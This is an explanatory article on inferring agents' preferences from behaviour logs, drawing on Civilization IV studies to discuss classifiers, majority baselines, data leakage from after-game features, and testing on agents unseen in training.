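# Inferring an agent's preferences from its behaviour, and testing the inference on agents never seen in training

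## What it means to infer preferences from behaviour

Preference inference uses a record of what an agent did to estimate what it is disposed to pursue. The agent may be a person or a program, and the record may be a series of offers in a negotiation or the log of a game. Computer scientists who build programs that deal with other agents call this agent modelling, or opponent modelling in competitive games. Video game researchers call it player modelling. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017), a survey of these fields, gives a definition that covers them all: a model of an agent is a function that takes some part of the observed history and returns a prediction about some property of the agent. The property can be the agent's next action, its current goal, or a label such as "aggressive".

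The first question is whether a program can work out what an agent prefers from a log of what it did. The second is whether the method still works on an unseen agent, meaning one that contributed nothing to the training data. A method can do well with known agents, whose games are in its training data, and badly with unseen ones. The strategy game Civilization IV is well suited to studying both questions because the preferences of its computer players are recorded in the game's files. Much of the evidence comes from two studies of the game: *Player Modeling in Civilization IV* (Spronck and den Teuling, 2010), from Tilburg University, and a master's thesis by Machado (2013) at the Universidade Federal de Minas Gerais in Brazil.

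### Predicting actions and inferring preferences

The simplest way to model another agent is to count how often it has made each move. In fictitious play, a game theory procedure from the early 1950s, each player treats these frequencies as the probabilities of the other's next move. If an opponent at rock-paper-scissors has played rock in 60 of 100 rounds, the model gives rock a probability of 0.6 in the next round.

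A single tally ignores circumstances, so later methods keep a separate tally for each situation, defined by the last few observations. But as Albrecht and Stone point out, a model that conditions on the last *n* observations, each with *m* possible values, may need up to *mⁿ* separate distributions. With ten possible observations and a memory of six steps, that makes a million tallies, most of which will stay empty because the agent never encountered those situations.

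Spronck and den Teuling use the name "action model" for a model that stores the action a player is most likely to take in a given situation. They grant that such a model is useful to a program whose job is to beat the player, since the next move is exactly what that program needs. Their own interest is in games that entertain or train people. A game of that sort needs to represent "what the player desires to accomplish or experience in the game", along with how capable the player is of getting it. They call this a preference model. (Their definition takes in skills as well, but their experiments deal with preferences alone.)

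They give two reasons for wanting a preference model: it has explanatory power, and it should carry over to situations in which nobody has watched the player. Suppose a player builds theatres in border cities, rejects a neighbour's proposal of a joint war, and spends on artists when the treasury is nearly empty. An action model treats these as three unconnected facts. A preference model replaces them with one, that this player puts culture first. That fact explains all three choices and also helps predict choices that haven't been observed, such as what the player will build after discovering a new technology.

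Albrecht and Stone make the same point about action models, whose records of past choices are hard to extend to new cases while the agent's preferences are unknown. Their remedy is to assume that the agent maximises some utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a number), search for the function that best fits the observed actions, and predict new actions by maximising that function. This works only as far as the agent is rational, and people make mistakes.

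Despite their advantages, preference models were rare when Spronck and den Teuling wrote. The two researchers attribute this to the fact that preferences, unlike actions, cannot be measured directly.

The claim that preferences carry over to new situations is about the same player in different circumstances. It does not imply that a program trained to recognise a preference in six players will recognise it in a seventh, so that needs a separate test. For the program to succeed, the preference has to produce similar behaviour from one agent to the next. One military-minded player might keep a huge standing army for the whole game, while another attacks early with a handful of units and then disbands them. A program trained only on games of the first kind cannot be expected to label the second player correctly.

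Whether the inference works on agents never seen in training matters to value learning, the proposal that an AI system learn what people value from evidence, including their behaviour, instead of pursuing an objective its designers fixed in advance. Such a system would have to serve people and handle situations that were not in its data. An inference valid only for the cases studied would fail there, where the designers most need the learning to work.

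### Civilization IV and its leaders

In Civilization IV, each player runs a civilisation that competes with one or more rivals on the same map. A game lasts up to 460 turns in the normal setup. On each turn, a player moves military units, manages cities, research and the economy, and negotiates with the other civilisations. There are six ways to win, some by conquest and others by scientific or cultural dominance. War is less common than in most strategy games, and Spronck and den Teuling note that neighbours spend most turns at peace, though the peace is often tense. Each player sees only part of what is going on. Having several ways to win makes the game useful for studying preferences, because players with different aims can behave differently.

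A named leader, usually a historical figure, represents each civilisation. When the computer controls a leader, numbers in the game's files influence what that leader does. The developers call most of these numbers "flavours". The higher the number for a flavour, the more the leader favours it, so a leader with a high number for culture tends to invest in culture. Spronck and den Teuling work with six flavours and one further number, for aggression. Here are the values for Alexander the Great and Hatshepsut, two of the leaders in their study:

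| Preference | What a higher number favours | Alexander | Hatshepsut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression | expanding and declaring war | 5 | 3 |
| Culture | investing in culture | 0 | 5 |
| Gold | investing in the economy | 0 | 0 |
| Growth | investing in food production | 2 | 0 |
| Military | investing in the military | 5 | 0 |
| Religion | investing in religion | 0 | 2 |
| Science | investing in research | 0 | 0 |

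Aggression runs from 1 to 5. Each leader has either one flavour at 10 and the rest at zero, or one at 5, one at 2 and the rest at zero. With six flavours, that allows 36 profiles (six with a single 10, and thirty with a 5 and a 2), and differences in aggression multiply that number. A study that trains on six leaders covers only a small part of this range, and an unseen leader may well combine preferences in a way that no training leader did.

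A leader may still pursue something for which its number is zero. Every civilisation has to produce food, for example, whatever its number for growth. The numbers bias a leader's decisions, and a program that sees only the decisions has to distinguish that bias from what every player does anyway.

Preferences in this sense are narrower than play style, the overall pattern of an agent's behaviour. Spronck and den Teuling first describe the leaders' behaviour as largely the product of their preferences. When discussing their results, however, they attribute the leaders' play styles mostly to special-purpose code written for particular leaders. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and the experiments support the later one.

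Tokugawa's play style hides the usual effects of his preference for science. His number for science in the files is 5, the highest of any leader in the training data. But he is also an isolationist who refuses to make deals with other players, and this holds back his research. Someone who watched his games without access to the files might reasonably conclude that he cared little for science.

Some researchers try to predict style directly. Albrecht and Stone describe classifiers for the strategy game Spring that sort players into groups such as "aggressive" and "defensive".

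### An answer to check against

*Player Modeling* (Yannakakis, Spronck and colleagues, 2013) points out that inferring a computer player's preferences is in one sense pointless, because a perfect model of the player already exists in the game's code. The code also makes computer players useful for testing, because it gives researchers a reliable answer, called the ground truth, that they can compare with the inferred preferences without having to interpret anything. A program that infers a culture value of 5, for example, is right if Hatshepsut played the game and wrong if Alexander did.

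A person's preferences are not written down in a file, so researchers have to ask people what they wanted or get observers to judge. Yannakakis and colleagues note that free comments are rich but disorderly, and that questionnaires restrict people to the answers the designer thought of. Behaviour alone does not solve the problem, because different states of mind can produce the same behaviour. In their example, a player who hardly touches the controls may be absorbed in thought, or may be bored and doing something else. When a program's inference about a person conflicts with that person's own account, it is often impossible to tell which is wrong. Spronck and den Teuling met this difficulty when they tried their model on two human players and had to derive the "true" preference values from the players' written comments.

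In Civilization IV, the preference numbers that serve as ground truth describe only one set of inputs to a leader's decisions. Special-purpose code is another input, which the numbers do not describe. The word "preference" here also does not imply any inner life, and Yannakakis and colleagues remark that such a character can hardly be credited with actual emotions. A leader's numbers stay the same throughout the game, whereas a person may set out to conquer a neighbour and settle for building a spaceship. In at least this respect, leaders' preferences are easier to infer than people's.

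### Classification and the majority baseline

Both Civilization IV studies treat the inference as supervised classification. The researcher collects many examples, each consisting of measured quantities, called features, and the correct answer, called the label. A feature might be the number of cities a player has at turn 200, and the label might be that player's culture value. A learning algorithm then searches for a rule that predicts the label from the features. This rule, called a classifier, assigns labels to unlabelled examples. Spronck and den Teuling train seven classifiers, one for each preference in the table. Machado simplifies the task by giving each classifier only two possible answers.

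The approach is flexible because the label can be almost anything a researcher can write down. Albrecht and Stone note two drawbacks. The approach may need a lot of data, and because the classifier is usually trained before the interaction with the agent begins, it can be difficult to correct during the interaction.

A program could score well on its training examples by memorising them, so researchers measure its accuracy on a test set kept out of training. When data are scarce, they often use cross-validation. In the ten-fold version, they split the data into ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, repeat this until each part has been the test set once, and average the ten results.

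What that average measures depends on how the data are split. If each example describes one turn of a game and the researcher splits the turns at random, turn 200 may land in the training data and turn 201 of the same game in the test data, so the classifier hardly has to generalise. Keeping each game whole tests the classifier on new games by known agents. The result measures performance on unseen agents only if all of each leader's games stay on the same side of the split. Spronck and den Teuling avoid the ambiguity by building separate test sets, one from new games between the six leaders they trained on and one from games between six other leaders.

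Accuracy also has to be compared with a baseline, usually the majority baseline, which is the accuracy obtained by always giving the most common answer in the test set. In the first of those test sets, with the known leaders, the culture value is 0 in 11,828 of 17,939 observations, so answering "0" every time would be right in 65.93% of cases. The baseline is close to two thirds because four of the six leaders have a culture value of 0 and each leader supplies roughly a sixth of the data. For growth, only Alexander has a value above zero, so the baseline is around 83%. An accuracy of 80% would therefore be well above the baseline for culture but below it for growth.

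Because baselines differ so much, a comparison between known and unseen agents has to use the margin over the baseline. Suppose a classifier scores 76% on known agents, where the baseline is 66%, and 80% on unseen agents, where the baseline is 85%. Its accuracy is four points higher on unseen agents, but its margin falls from ten points above the baseline to five points below it. The generalisation gap is this fall of fifteen points.

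The majority baseline is a harder standard for unseen agents than it looks, because it uses the most common answer in the new group, information the classifier does not have. For growth, the most common value among the six training leaders is 0, but four of the six unseen leaders have a 2. Always answering 0 would be right for about a third of the unseen leaders, while the baseline is right for about two thirds. For culture, none of the six unseen leaders has a value above 0, so the baseline is 100% and even a perfect classifier could only match it.

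## From game logs to a preference classifier

To train their seven classifiers, Spronck and den Teuling needed many games in which the computer controlled both sides. Civilization IV does not normally allow this, so they adapted a modification called AiAutoPlay that lets the computer control every civilisation. Six leaders then fought duels on a "tiny" map, starting on the same continent, at a difficulty setting that favours neither player. Each of the fifteen pairs played eight games, for a total of 120 games, 40 per leader. Machado's thesis uses the same pipeline but differs in the features, labels and learning methods.

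At the end of every turn, the program wrote one row of measurements describing the game from one player's side. Games lasted between 240 and 460 turns. Spronck and den Teuling discarded the first 100 turns of each game because early turns go much the same way whoever the leader is. This left almost 55,000 training rows, roughly 9,000 per leader. These totals make sense only if each game produced two logs, one for each player, with about 230 usable rows in each.

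The number of rows overstates the evidence, because adjacent rows mostly repeat each other. The classifiers effectively learn from 240 logs by six leaders. All the games were duels, so a leader who would normally trade with one neighbour and fight another had only one neighbour to deal with.

### Base and composite features

Spronck and den Teuling recorded all the data that the game's own AI could easily obtain and that a human player could also obtain, even when playing against another human. This gave them 25 base features, including the number of cities and units, population, land, wealth, score, declarations of war, and values for the economy, industry, agriculture, culture and military power. Machado's thesis counts 21 base features, so "all the features" does not mean exactly the same set in both studies.

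A base feature describes one player at one moment, so it cannot show whether the player's culture is rising or falling, or whether the opponent has more. Composite features show this by comparing a value with the same player's value on earlier turns or with the opponent's value.

Suppose Hatshepsut is playing Alexander and the feature is culture gained per turn. From turn 196 to turn 200, her values are 120, 122, 125, 125 and 128. His value at turn 200 is 84. Writing *x(t)* for her value at turn *t* and *y(t)* for his, the row for turn 200 contains:

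| Feature | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | x(t) | 128 |
| Change per turn | x(t) − x(t−1) | 128 − 125 = 3 |
| Five-turn average | [x(t) + x(t−1) + x(t−2) + x(t−3) + x(t−4)] / 5 | 620 / 5 = 124 |
| Difference from the opponent | x(t) − y(t) | 128 − 84 = 44 |

In the row written from Alexander's side, the base value is 84 and the difference is −44. The five-turn average smooths out brief jumps, which matters for quantities like stored gold that can fall sharply after one large purchase.

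Spronck and den Teuling report over 100 composite features. Three for each of the 25 base features would give only 75, so the list presumably also includes combinations, such as the change in a player's lead over the opponent. If Alexander's value at turn 199 was 83, Hatshepsut's lead grew from 42 to 44, so this feature would equal 2.

Composite features matter because the classifier labels each row separately, without using earlier rows, so each row must already contain any game history the classifier needs.

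### What the logs reveal about preferences

None of this guarantees that the measurements differ between leaders with different preferences. In *Agents Behavior and Preferences Characterization in Civilization IV* (2011), Machado, Rocha and Chaimowicz checked the Tilburg logs for such differences. They complained that earlier work had fed the data to learning algorithms without first trying to understand it. For each preference, they chose one leader who had it and one whose value for it was zero, then compared how relevant quantities changed over the game.

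They used linear regression, which finds the straight line that best fits a set of points. The line has the form *y = b₀ + b₁t*, where *t* is the turn, *b₀* is the starting level and *b₁* is the slope. For each leader, they averaged a quantity over all 40 matches at each turn and fitted a line to the resulting 460 averages.

Culture gave the clearest result. The total culture score curves steeply upward, but its fifth root rises in an almost straight line, so Machado and colleagues fitted lines to the fifth root. Hatshepsut, with a culture value of 5, had a slope of 0.0194 and a starting level of 2.14. Alexander, with a value of 0, had a slope of 0.0183 and a starting level of 1.78. The differences in slope and starting level were both significant at the 99% level. These small differences in the fifth root correspond to a large gap in the score itself. At turn 200, the fitted lines give Hatshepsut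 about 7,900 points and Alexander about 4,750.

The same lines show why a raw culture score is ambiguous. Alexander's average reaches 7,900 at about turn 232, so a score of 7,900 could belong to Hatshepsut at turn 200 or to Alexander 32 turns later. A classifier needs another feature to distinguish them. The lead over the opponent helps, since both players are always at the same turn.

Gold was a poor indicator of preference. Mansa Musa has a gold value of 5 and Louis XIV has 0, yet Louis XIV's income grew slightly faster, with a slope of 0.385 against 0.342. The margins of error (0.031 and 0.075) overlap, so the regression cannot separate the two leaders. Stored gold fluctuated too much for the lines to fit well, and the researchers concluded that a player who hoards gold is wasting it anyway.

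They attribute the contrast to how many other things affect each quantity. Only buildings produce culture, so an interest in culture shows fairly clearly in the logs. Every player needs gold, though, and can get it in many ways. Founding a city costs gold at first, while an interest in culture expands a civilisation's borders and brings in more resources. Louis XIV has a culture value of 5, which may be why he earns as much as a leader who favours gold.

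Land had a similar problem. Alexander is the leader with the growth preference, but his territory did not expand measurably faster than Hatshepsut's, because her culture pushed her borders outwards. The number of cities did differ: up to turn 220, Alexander's average rose by 0.0314 cities per turn and Hatshepsut's by 0.0296, a difference significant at the 99% level. After that, most of the free land was gone and both averages barely changed.

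Statistical significance is little evidence here that the number of cities would be useful to a classifier. Alexander gained a city about every 32 turns and Hatshepsut about every 34, so the fitted lines are only a third of a city apart by turn 220. The number of cities in any single game is a whole number, and losing one border town would wipe out the difference. Spronck and den Teuling made a similar point when they suggested that their data contain no clear sign of a mild interest in growth.

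The same caution applies to all these regressions. The culture lines explain more than 99% of the variation in the averages, but averaging over 40 matches removes most of the differences between games, and a classifier has to label a row from one game. Each comparison also covers only two leaders, who differ in several preferences and in their special-purpose code. Hatshepsut's higher culture score is what we would expect from her culture value, but this pair alone cannot show that the value caused it. As a next step, Machado and colleagues proposed comparing different leaders with the same preference.

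A classifier can combine many quantities, so it may still succeed when one of them gives a poor result. Spronck and den Teuling's classifier beat the majority baseline for gold on known leaders, so it probably recognised Mansa Musa by something other than his income.

### The missing first 100 turns

The regressions also raise doubts about discarding the first 100 turns. Machado and colleagues accept that the earlier studies had indirectly shown a benefit, but they consider 100 turns a large part of the game to remove and leave the question open. The cut removes 22% of a 460-turn game and 42% of a 240-turn game. Across the 240 training logs, it removed 24,000 rows.

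For growth, cutting the first 100 turns removes nearly half of the 220 turns in which civilisations expand, so the classifier loses much of the period in which the change per turn could be informative. Most of the difference between the leaders remains in the data, because Alexander's faster expansion gives him a fitted lead in cities of only about 0.1 at turn 100, rising to 0.3 at turn 220.

Culture scores are a better reason to keep some early turns. In the fitted lines, Hatshepsut has about 1,130 points at turn 100 and Alexander has about 610, a ratio of 1.8. By turn 300, the ratio has fallen to 1.6. This suggests that the leaders' culture scores diverge well before turn 100, even if early turns look alike in most other respects.

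Leaving out these turns would also make it harder for a game to adapt to its player early on, because the classifier would have no training examples from the opening and its predictions there would be guesses.

### Graded values or present and absent

Each row also needs a label, which comes from the game's files and describes the leader regardless of what she was doing that turn. Every row from Hatshepsut's side gets a culture value of 5, even those from turns when she was fighting off an invasion and had no resources to spare for culture.

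Spronck and den Teuling use the actual values as labels. In their training data, gold and military can each be 0, 2 or 5; culture and science, 0 or 5; growth and religion, 0 or 2; and aggression, 1, 3, 4 or 5. These labels preserve the difference between a mild and a strong preference, which Machado and colleagues call "average interest" and "high interest".

An ordinary classifier treats preference values as separate categories with no order, so if the correct value for gold is 5, a guess of 2 counts as just as wrong as a guess of 0. It also can't predict a value that was absent from its training data. A leader with a culture value of 2 or 10 would be impossible to label correctly, so Spronck and den Teuling chose unseen leaders whose values all occurred in the training set. Finally, some values have very few examples. Napoleon is the only training leader with a gold value of 2, and Mansa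 Musa is the only one with a 5.

Machado's thesis uses only two labels for each preference, present and absent. Napoleon and Mansa Musa therefore get the same label for gold, which gives the classifier two examples of leaders who favour it. But a leader with a slight interest in gold also gets the same label as one who puts it first, although their games may look very different.

Among the six leaders in the 2010 training set, culture, growth, religion and science each have only two values, so both methods divide the leaders in the same way. The methods produce different divisions for gold and military. Aggression is never zero, so someone has to choose the value at which it counts as present.

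### How the four classifiers decide

Spronck and den Teuling tried five learning methods in preliminary experiments and chose a support vector machine. They ran it with the default settings of Weka, a collection of machine-learning programs. Machado's thesis compares a support vector machine with Naive Bayes, AdaBoost and JRip. All four learn from the same kind of labelled rows.

A **support vector machine** treats each row as a point in space, with one dimension for each feature. Training searches for a boundary that separates the two classes by the widest possible gap. Real classes overlap, so the method accepts some points on the wrong side in exchange for a wider gap. Only the points in or near the gap, or on the wrong side of the boundary, determine its position. These points are called support vectors.

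With a flat boundary, the rule is a weighted sum. Suppose training gives the culture lead a weight of 0.05 and the number of war declarations a weight of −0.4, and adds a constant of −1. At turn 200 in the invented game, Hatshepsut has a lead of 44. If she has declared war once, her score is 0.05 × 44 − 0.4 − 1 = 0.8. A positive score means "culture present". A preference with three possible values needs several such boundaries, for example one for each pair of values, followed by a vote. The 2010 study used a version called sequential minimal optimization, named after its training procedure, which finds the boundary by solving a long series of very small problems.

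**Naive Bayes** works with probabilities. It first counts how common each class is, then estimates how each feature is distributed within each class. To label a row, it multiplies these figures together:

P(class | features) ∝ P(class) × P(feature 1 | class) × P(feature 2 | class) × …

The classifier picks the class with the largest product. The method is called "naive" because multiplying assumes that the features are independent within each class, which the composite features plainly are not. Two of the six training leaders favour culture, so the odds that a leader favours culture start at 1 to 2. If a culture rate of 128 is three times as likely for those two as for the others, the odds become 3 to 2, a probability of 60%. The five-turn average of 124 is almost the same information, but Naive Bayes multiplies by three again and the odds become 9 to 2, or 82%. With over 100 overlapping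 features, it can assign a class a very high probability on very little evidence.

**AdaBoost** combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. A weak classifier may be as simple as a single threshold, such as "culture present if the lead is above 30". After training the first classifier, AdaBoost gives more weight to the rows it misclassified, trains the next on the reweighted data, and repeats the process. Each classifier gets a vote of ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε), where ε is its weighted error rate. An error rate of 30% gives a vote of 0.42, while one of 45% gives 0.10. AdaBoost then predicts the label with the larger total vote. The reweighting helps with difficult cases, but it can make the method concentrate on unusual games, such as one in which Hatshepsut lost half her cities early and never recovered.

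**JRip** produces a list of if-then rules. It usually begins with the rarer class and builds a rule one condition at a time until the rule picks out few rows from any other class. It then tests the rule on held-out rows and drops conditions that do not help there. Next it removes the rows the rule covers and looks for another rule to cover the rest. A finished list might read: if the culture lead is above 30 and the culture rate is above 100, then culture is present; otherwise it is absent. The invented row meets both conditions. A person can read these rules and notice when one makes no sense as evidence of a preference, which is much harder to do with a weighted sum of more than 100 features.

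## Why after-game information cannot be used during the game

Suppose JRip learned from the Civilization IV logs that if the player won by conquest, then military is present. This rule makes sense for a finished game, but it is useless at turn 150 because nobody has won yet.

A classifier may use a feature at turn *t* only if the feature can be computed from *h(t)*, everything an observer has seen by the end of that turn. A feature *f* is therefore available at turn *t* if *f(t) = g(h(t))* for some function *g*. One way to check a feature is to compare two games that are identical through turn *t* and then diverge. An available feature must have the same value at turn *t* in both, since it depends only on their shared history.

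Two features in Machado's data, "VictoryType" and "Peace" (numbers 129 and 130 in his list), fail this check. When a row from turn 150 includes both, the game could still end in different ways. Alexander might conquer his opponent at turn 240, or the opponent might hold out and win the space race at turn 400. These two games are identical at turn 150 but have different victory types, so the victory type can only have been added to the row after the game ended.

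In Machado's data, "Peace" describes the finished game, as the victory type does, so it is not available during play. A player can see at turn 150 whether the two civilisations are at war, so a feature that described relations on that turn would be available.

Some violations are harder to spot. The change per turn and the five-turn average use only current and past values, so they are available during the game, but a five-turn average centred on turn 150 would need values from turns 151 and 152. The fraction of the game completed is also unavailable because it depends on the game's final length, which is unknown at turn 150. That turn is 63% of the way through a 240-turn game but 33% of the way through a 460-turn game. Dividing a player's culture score by the highest score that player reaches in the game looks like harmless rescaling, but the highest score may come later.

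The rule applies only to the classifier's inputs when it makes a guess. A researcher can still use the results of old games as labels, for example to train a second classifier that predicts the victory type from the situation at turn 150. The preference classifier could then use the predicted victory type, because the prediction is computed from the history. This might not help much, since the prediction adds no information about the current game to the original features.

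Which information is available also depends on the observer. Spronck and den Teuling used only information that a human player could obtain, which excludes the game's hidden data. The victory type meets that requirement, but both players learn it only when the game ends, so it can't be used during play.

### Three time frames

Machado distinguishes three time frames for modelling a player. He takes them from Laviers, Sukthankar and colleagues (2009), in *Improving Offensive Performance Through Opponent Modeling*, a study of a simulated American football game called Rush 2008:

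- Online tracking predicts the immediate actions of individual players, such as a pass or a feint.
- Online strategy recognition tries to identify the strategy of a whole team while play is still going on.
- Off-line review looks for general strengths, weaknesses and tendencies, and players use the findings in training.

In Civilization IV, predicting whether Alexander will attack next turn would be online tracking. Estimating at turn 150 how much he favours the military is closest to online strategy recognition. Estimating the same thing from the complete log is off-line (after-game) review. Tracking and strategy recognition happen in real time, so the availability rule applies to both.

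Laviers and colleagues built the rule into their training procedure. In their game, the defence runs one of eight plays from a known formation, and the program has to recognise the play early enough to change the attack. They simulated every combination of eight offensive and eight defensive plays 40 times from each of 12 starting formations, for a total of 30,720 simulated plays. They then trained separate support vector machines for different lengths of observation, from two time steps up to ten, so the classifier for step 3 was trained without any data from step 4 onward.

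At step 2 the accuracy was 12.5%, the same as guessing among eight plays, because the players had hardly moved from their starting positions. It jumped to 96.88% at step 3 and was 96.81% at step 10, so the later observations did not improve it. Step 3 was still early enough to switch plays. The program looked for a similar enough offensive play that had done better against that defence, and the average gain rose from 2.82 to 3.65 yards per play.

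Such a jump is unlikely in Civilization IV, because a leader's military value only biases a long series of decisions, whereas a football play is a script that sends each player to a particular spot. The 97% result also applies only to known strategies, since all eight defensive plays were in the training data.

The football study does show how to report a live result, by giving the accuracy at each point in time. Spronck and den Teuling's percentages pool all the rows from turn 101 to the end of the game, so they cannot show whether an estimate at turn 150 is less accurate than one at turn 400. Pooling also gives long games more weight, since a 460-turn game supplies 360 rows per player and a 240-turn game only 140.

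### Perfect scores from two features

With all 130 features, three of Machado's four classifiers reached 100% accuracy on the military and religion preferences of known leaders. The two results are the same because each training leader has exactly one of these preferences. According to the thesis, "VictoryType" and "Peace" separate the preferences by themselves.

A perfect score is surprising here. Hatshepsut and Mansa Musa favour religion, and the other four leaders favour the military, so eight of the fifteen pairings match a religious leader against a military one. Both logs of such a duel describe the same game. If both logs had the same victory type and the same entry for peace, any rule based on those entries would give both players the same label and be wrong for half the rows in those eight pairings. Even if it made no mistakes in the other seven, its accuracy could not exceed about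 73%.

The entries must therefore have differed between the two sides, perhaps because each log recorded the result from its own player's point of view. Even then, religious leaders would have to finish every game in the data in ways that military leaders never did, and strategy games rarely divide that cleanly. One possible explanation is that the way someone filled in the two columns revealed which leader was playing, but the scores alone cannot confirm this.

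Machado removed both features because, he states, the data for the unseen leaders did not include them. The other 128 features describe the current turn or earlier turns, so removing the two also simulated use during a live game. The thesis uses these 128 features to compare known and unseen leaders. The removal was partly luck, because nothing in the procedure would have required it if the unseen leaders' data had included the two features. The 100% could then have stood as the result for a task that no program can perform during a game.

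If someone ran the 130-feature classifiers at turn 150, the two entries would be blank. JRip's conditions on the victory type would never hold, so rows that depended on them would fall through to the last line of the rule list and get the default label. A support vector machine needs a number for every dimension, so the program would have to substitute one, such as the training average, which is the same for everyone. Naive Bayes would handle the blanks best, because it can leave the missing factors out of its product.

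Blanking the columns after training also doesn't undo their effect on the classifier. JRip stops adding rules once it has covered the examples. If the victory type and peace already sort every row correctly, it won't add rules about units, cities or declarations of war. A researcher who discovers such features has to delete them and retrain the classifier from scratch.

### Leakage

Data scientists call this problem leakage. Kaufman, Rosset and Perlich (2011), in *Leakage in Data Mining*, define it as the introduction of information about the target (what the model has to predict) that should not be available. They point to controversies over leakage in several public competitions, including the INFORMS 2010 Data Mining Challenge.

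The UCSB Library's teaching page *Data leakage* (2025) defines leakage as the mistaken use in training of information that would not be available when the model makes its prediction. Leakage leads people to expect too much of the model, which then performs poorly on new data. IBM gives the example of a model for detecting credit card fraud. The historical records include a column for whether the bank received a chargeback, a reversal of the payment. Chargebacks usually come after someone has detected the fraud, so the column predicts fraud very well in old data but is empty when a new payment comes in.

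The chargeback and the victory type get into the data the same way. A finished table has one row per payment or per turn, and every value in a row looks as if it became known at the same time.

To prevent leakage, Kaufman and colleagues propose a way of managing the data, followed by a separation between what the model learns from and what it has to predict. For game logs, this could mean storing each value with the turn on which it became known. When the program builds the row for turn 150, it would use only values stamped 150 or earlier. "VictoryType" would be stamped with the final turn and so be left out of every earlier row, and nobody would have to judge 130 columns by their names. Kaufman and colleagues also describe ways to detect leakage for people who had no control over how the data were collected, which is usually the case when working with another group's logs.

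Leakage affects scientific research as well as industry. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), as summarised in DataEval's *Data Leakage*, trace it to two faults. The first is failing to keep the training and test sets separate, as happens when a researcher splits the turns of a game at random. The second is using a test set that does not come from the distribution of interest, meaning the cases for which the researcher claims the model works.

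"VictoryType" is an example of the second fault, so a careful split does not catch it. A researcher can keep every game whole, and even keep all of a leader's games on one side of the split, and still test the classifier on rows that contain the game's result. The classifier then scores well on both the training and test sets by using information that rows from a live game never contain.

### The same features in after-game review

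Whether a feature leaks depends on the question it is used to answer. A designer trying to work out a player's preferences after the game has finished can use the victory type, the final score and anything else in the log. For example, a cultural victory won with an army of six units is relevant evidence. Machado's 130-feature classifiers would be valid for this task, apart from the doubt about what the two columns contain.

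Results from one game can also be used in the next. Laviers and colleagues mention a football goalkeeper who checked a penalty taker's past kicks on his iPod, saw that the taker tended to kick left, and saved the shot. Similarly, a program at turn 150 of today's game can use information about how a player won last week's game, provided it knows that this is the same player.

Machado's regressions on gold show why it is tempting to use a game's result in a live estimate. Over all games, they did not distinguish Mansa Musa's income from Louis XIV's, although only Mansa Musa favours gold. When the games are split by result, Louis XIV accumulates gold faster than Mansa Musa in wins and slower in losses. A fast-growing treasury therefore suggests Mansa Musa if the agent lost and Louis XIV if it won.

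Suppose, as an invented example, that in lost games the treasury grows fast 60% of the time for Mansa Musa and 30% of the time for Louis XIV, and that these figures are swapped in won games. Someone who knows the result and sees a fast-growing treasury can double the odds on Mansa Musa if the game was lost, or halve them if it was won. At turn 150 the result is still unknown. If each leader is equally likely to win or lose, the chance of a fast-growing treasury is 45% for both, so seeing one does not help identify the leader.

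Even in after-game review, splitting games into wins and losses can mislead. A leader's preferences influence which games he wins, so the games Louis XIV won may differ from those Mansa Musa won in the opponent, the land available or the length of the game. Within the wins or the losses, the difference in gold between the two leaders may come from these differences rather than from any interest in gold.

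### Accumulating evidence over turns

A live estimate cannot use the game's result, but it can combine evidence from many turns. Spronck and den Teuling's classifier labels each row separately, so combining the evidence would be an extra step.

The usual way is to multiply odds, as Naive Bayes does with features. Start with the odds that a leader favours culture, which are 1 to 2 for the six training leaders. Suppose that what the program sees on each turn is 1.2 times as likely if the leader favours culture as it is otherwise. This figure is the likelihood ratio. If the turns are independent, then after *n* turns:

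odds = ½ × 1.2ⁿ

To turn odds into a probability, divide them by one plus the odds.

| Independent turns | Combined likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability of a culture preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 33% |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 38% |
| 4 | 2.07 | 1.04 | 51% |
| 10 | 6.19 | 3.10 | 76% |
| 20 | 38.34 | 19.17 | 95% |

One turn provides almost no evidence, but 20 together give about 95%. However, turns in Civilization IV are far from independent. If Hatshepsut builds a theatre on turn 180, it adds to her culture on every later turn, so the formula counts that one decision repeatedly.

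If the 20 turns carry only as much information as four independent ones, the probability is about 51%. Four is plausible because five-turn averages from neighbouring turns share four of their five values, and 20 turns contain only four such averages that don't overlap. Even those four are related, since a player who was rich in culture five turns ago is probably still rich in it, so 51% may be too high.

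A program can correct for this by giving each turn less weight. For example, raising each likelihood ratio to the power 0.2 makes 20 turns count as four. The right power has to come from data. Researchers could adjust it on games kept out of training until the program is right about 70% of the time when it gives a probability of 70%.

The football study's method avoids the problem because each classifier receives the whole sequence of observations as one example and can learn how the steps depend on one another. But the method needs many complete sequences. Laviers and colleagues had 2,560 simulated plays for each starting formation, while the Tilburg training set has only 240 logs, each of which would give a turn-150 classifier one example.

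More turns don't help when the evidence misleads in the same direction each time. Tokugawa would cause this problem because his isolationism hides his preference for science. Suppose an observer expects leaders who favour science to research quickly. One of the six training leaders favours science, so the observer starts with odds of 1 to 5. Suppose also that a turn of slow research is 1.2 times as likely from a leader who doesn't favour science as from one who does. After 20 such turns, treated as independent, the observer would put the probability that Tokugawa favours science at about 0.5%, and further slow turns would lower it.

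## Testing the classifier on unseen agents

A classifier that uses only information available during play can still fail on a new leader. How the researcher splits the data determines whether a test reveals this failure.

### Splitting by turn, by match or by agent

| What the researcher holds out | What the classifier has already seen | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Single turns | Other turns of the same match | It can label missing turns of a match it knows |
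| Whole matches | Other matches by the same leader | It can label new matches by a leader it knows |
| All of an agent's matches | Only matches between other agents | It can label a leader it has never met |

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, give an example with four people. Two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. A program has ten records of each person and has to diagnose the disease from walking speed. If the researcher holds out one record of the healthy person who walks at 0.4, the other nine stay in the training data. The program learns from them that people who walk at 0.4 are healthy, so it classifies the held-out record correctly. If the researcher holds out all ten records of that person, the nearest remaining speeds belong to the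 two patients, so the program wrongly diagnoses Parkinson's. When the patient who walks at 0.6 is held out, it wrongly classifies that patient as healthy. Holding out whole people instead of single records lowers the program's accuracy from 100% to about 50%.

The program scored 100% by identifying people, which is much easier than diagnosing them. Similarly, a classifier that recognises Hatshepsut's games can give her a culture value of 5 without having learned how an interest in culture generally shows in an agent's play. Splitting the data by match doesn't expose this, because her other matches are in the training data.

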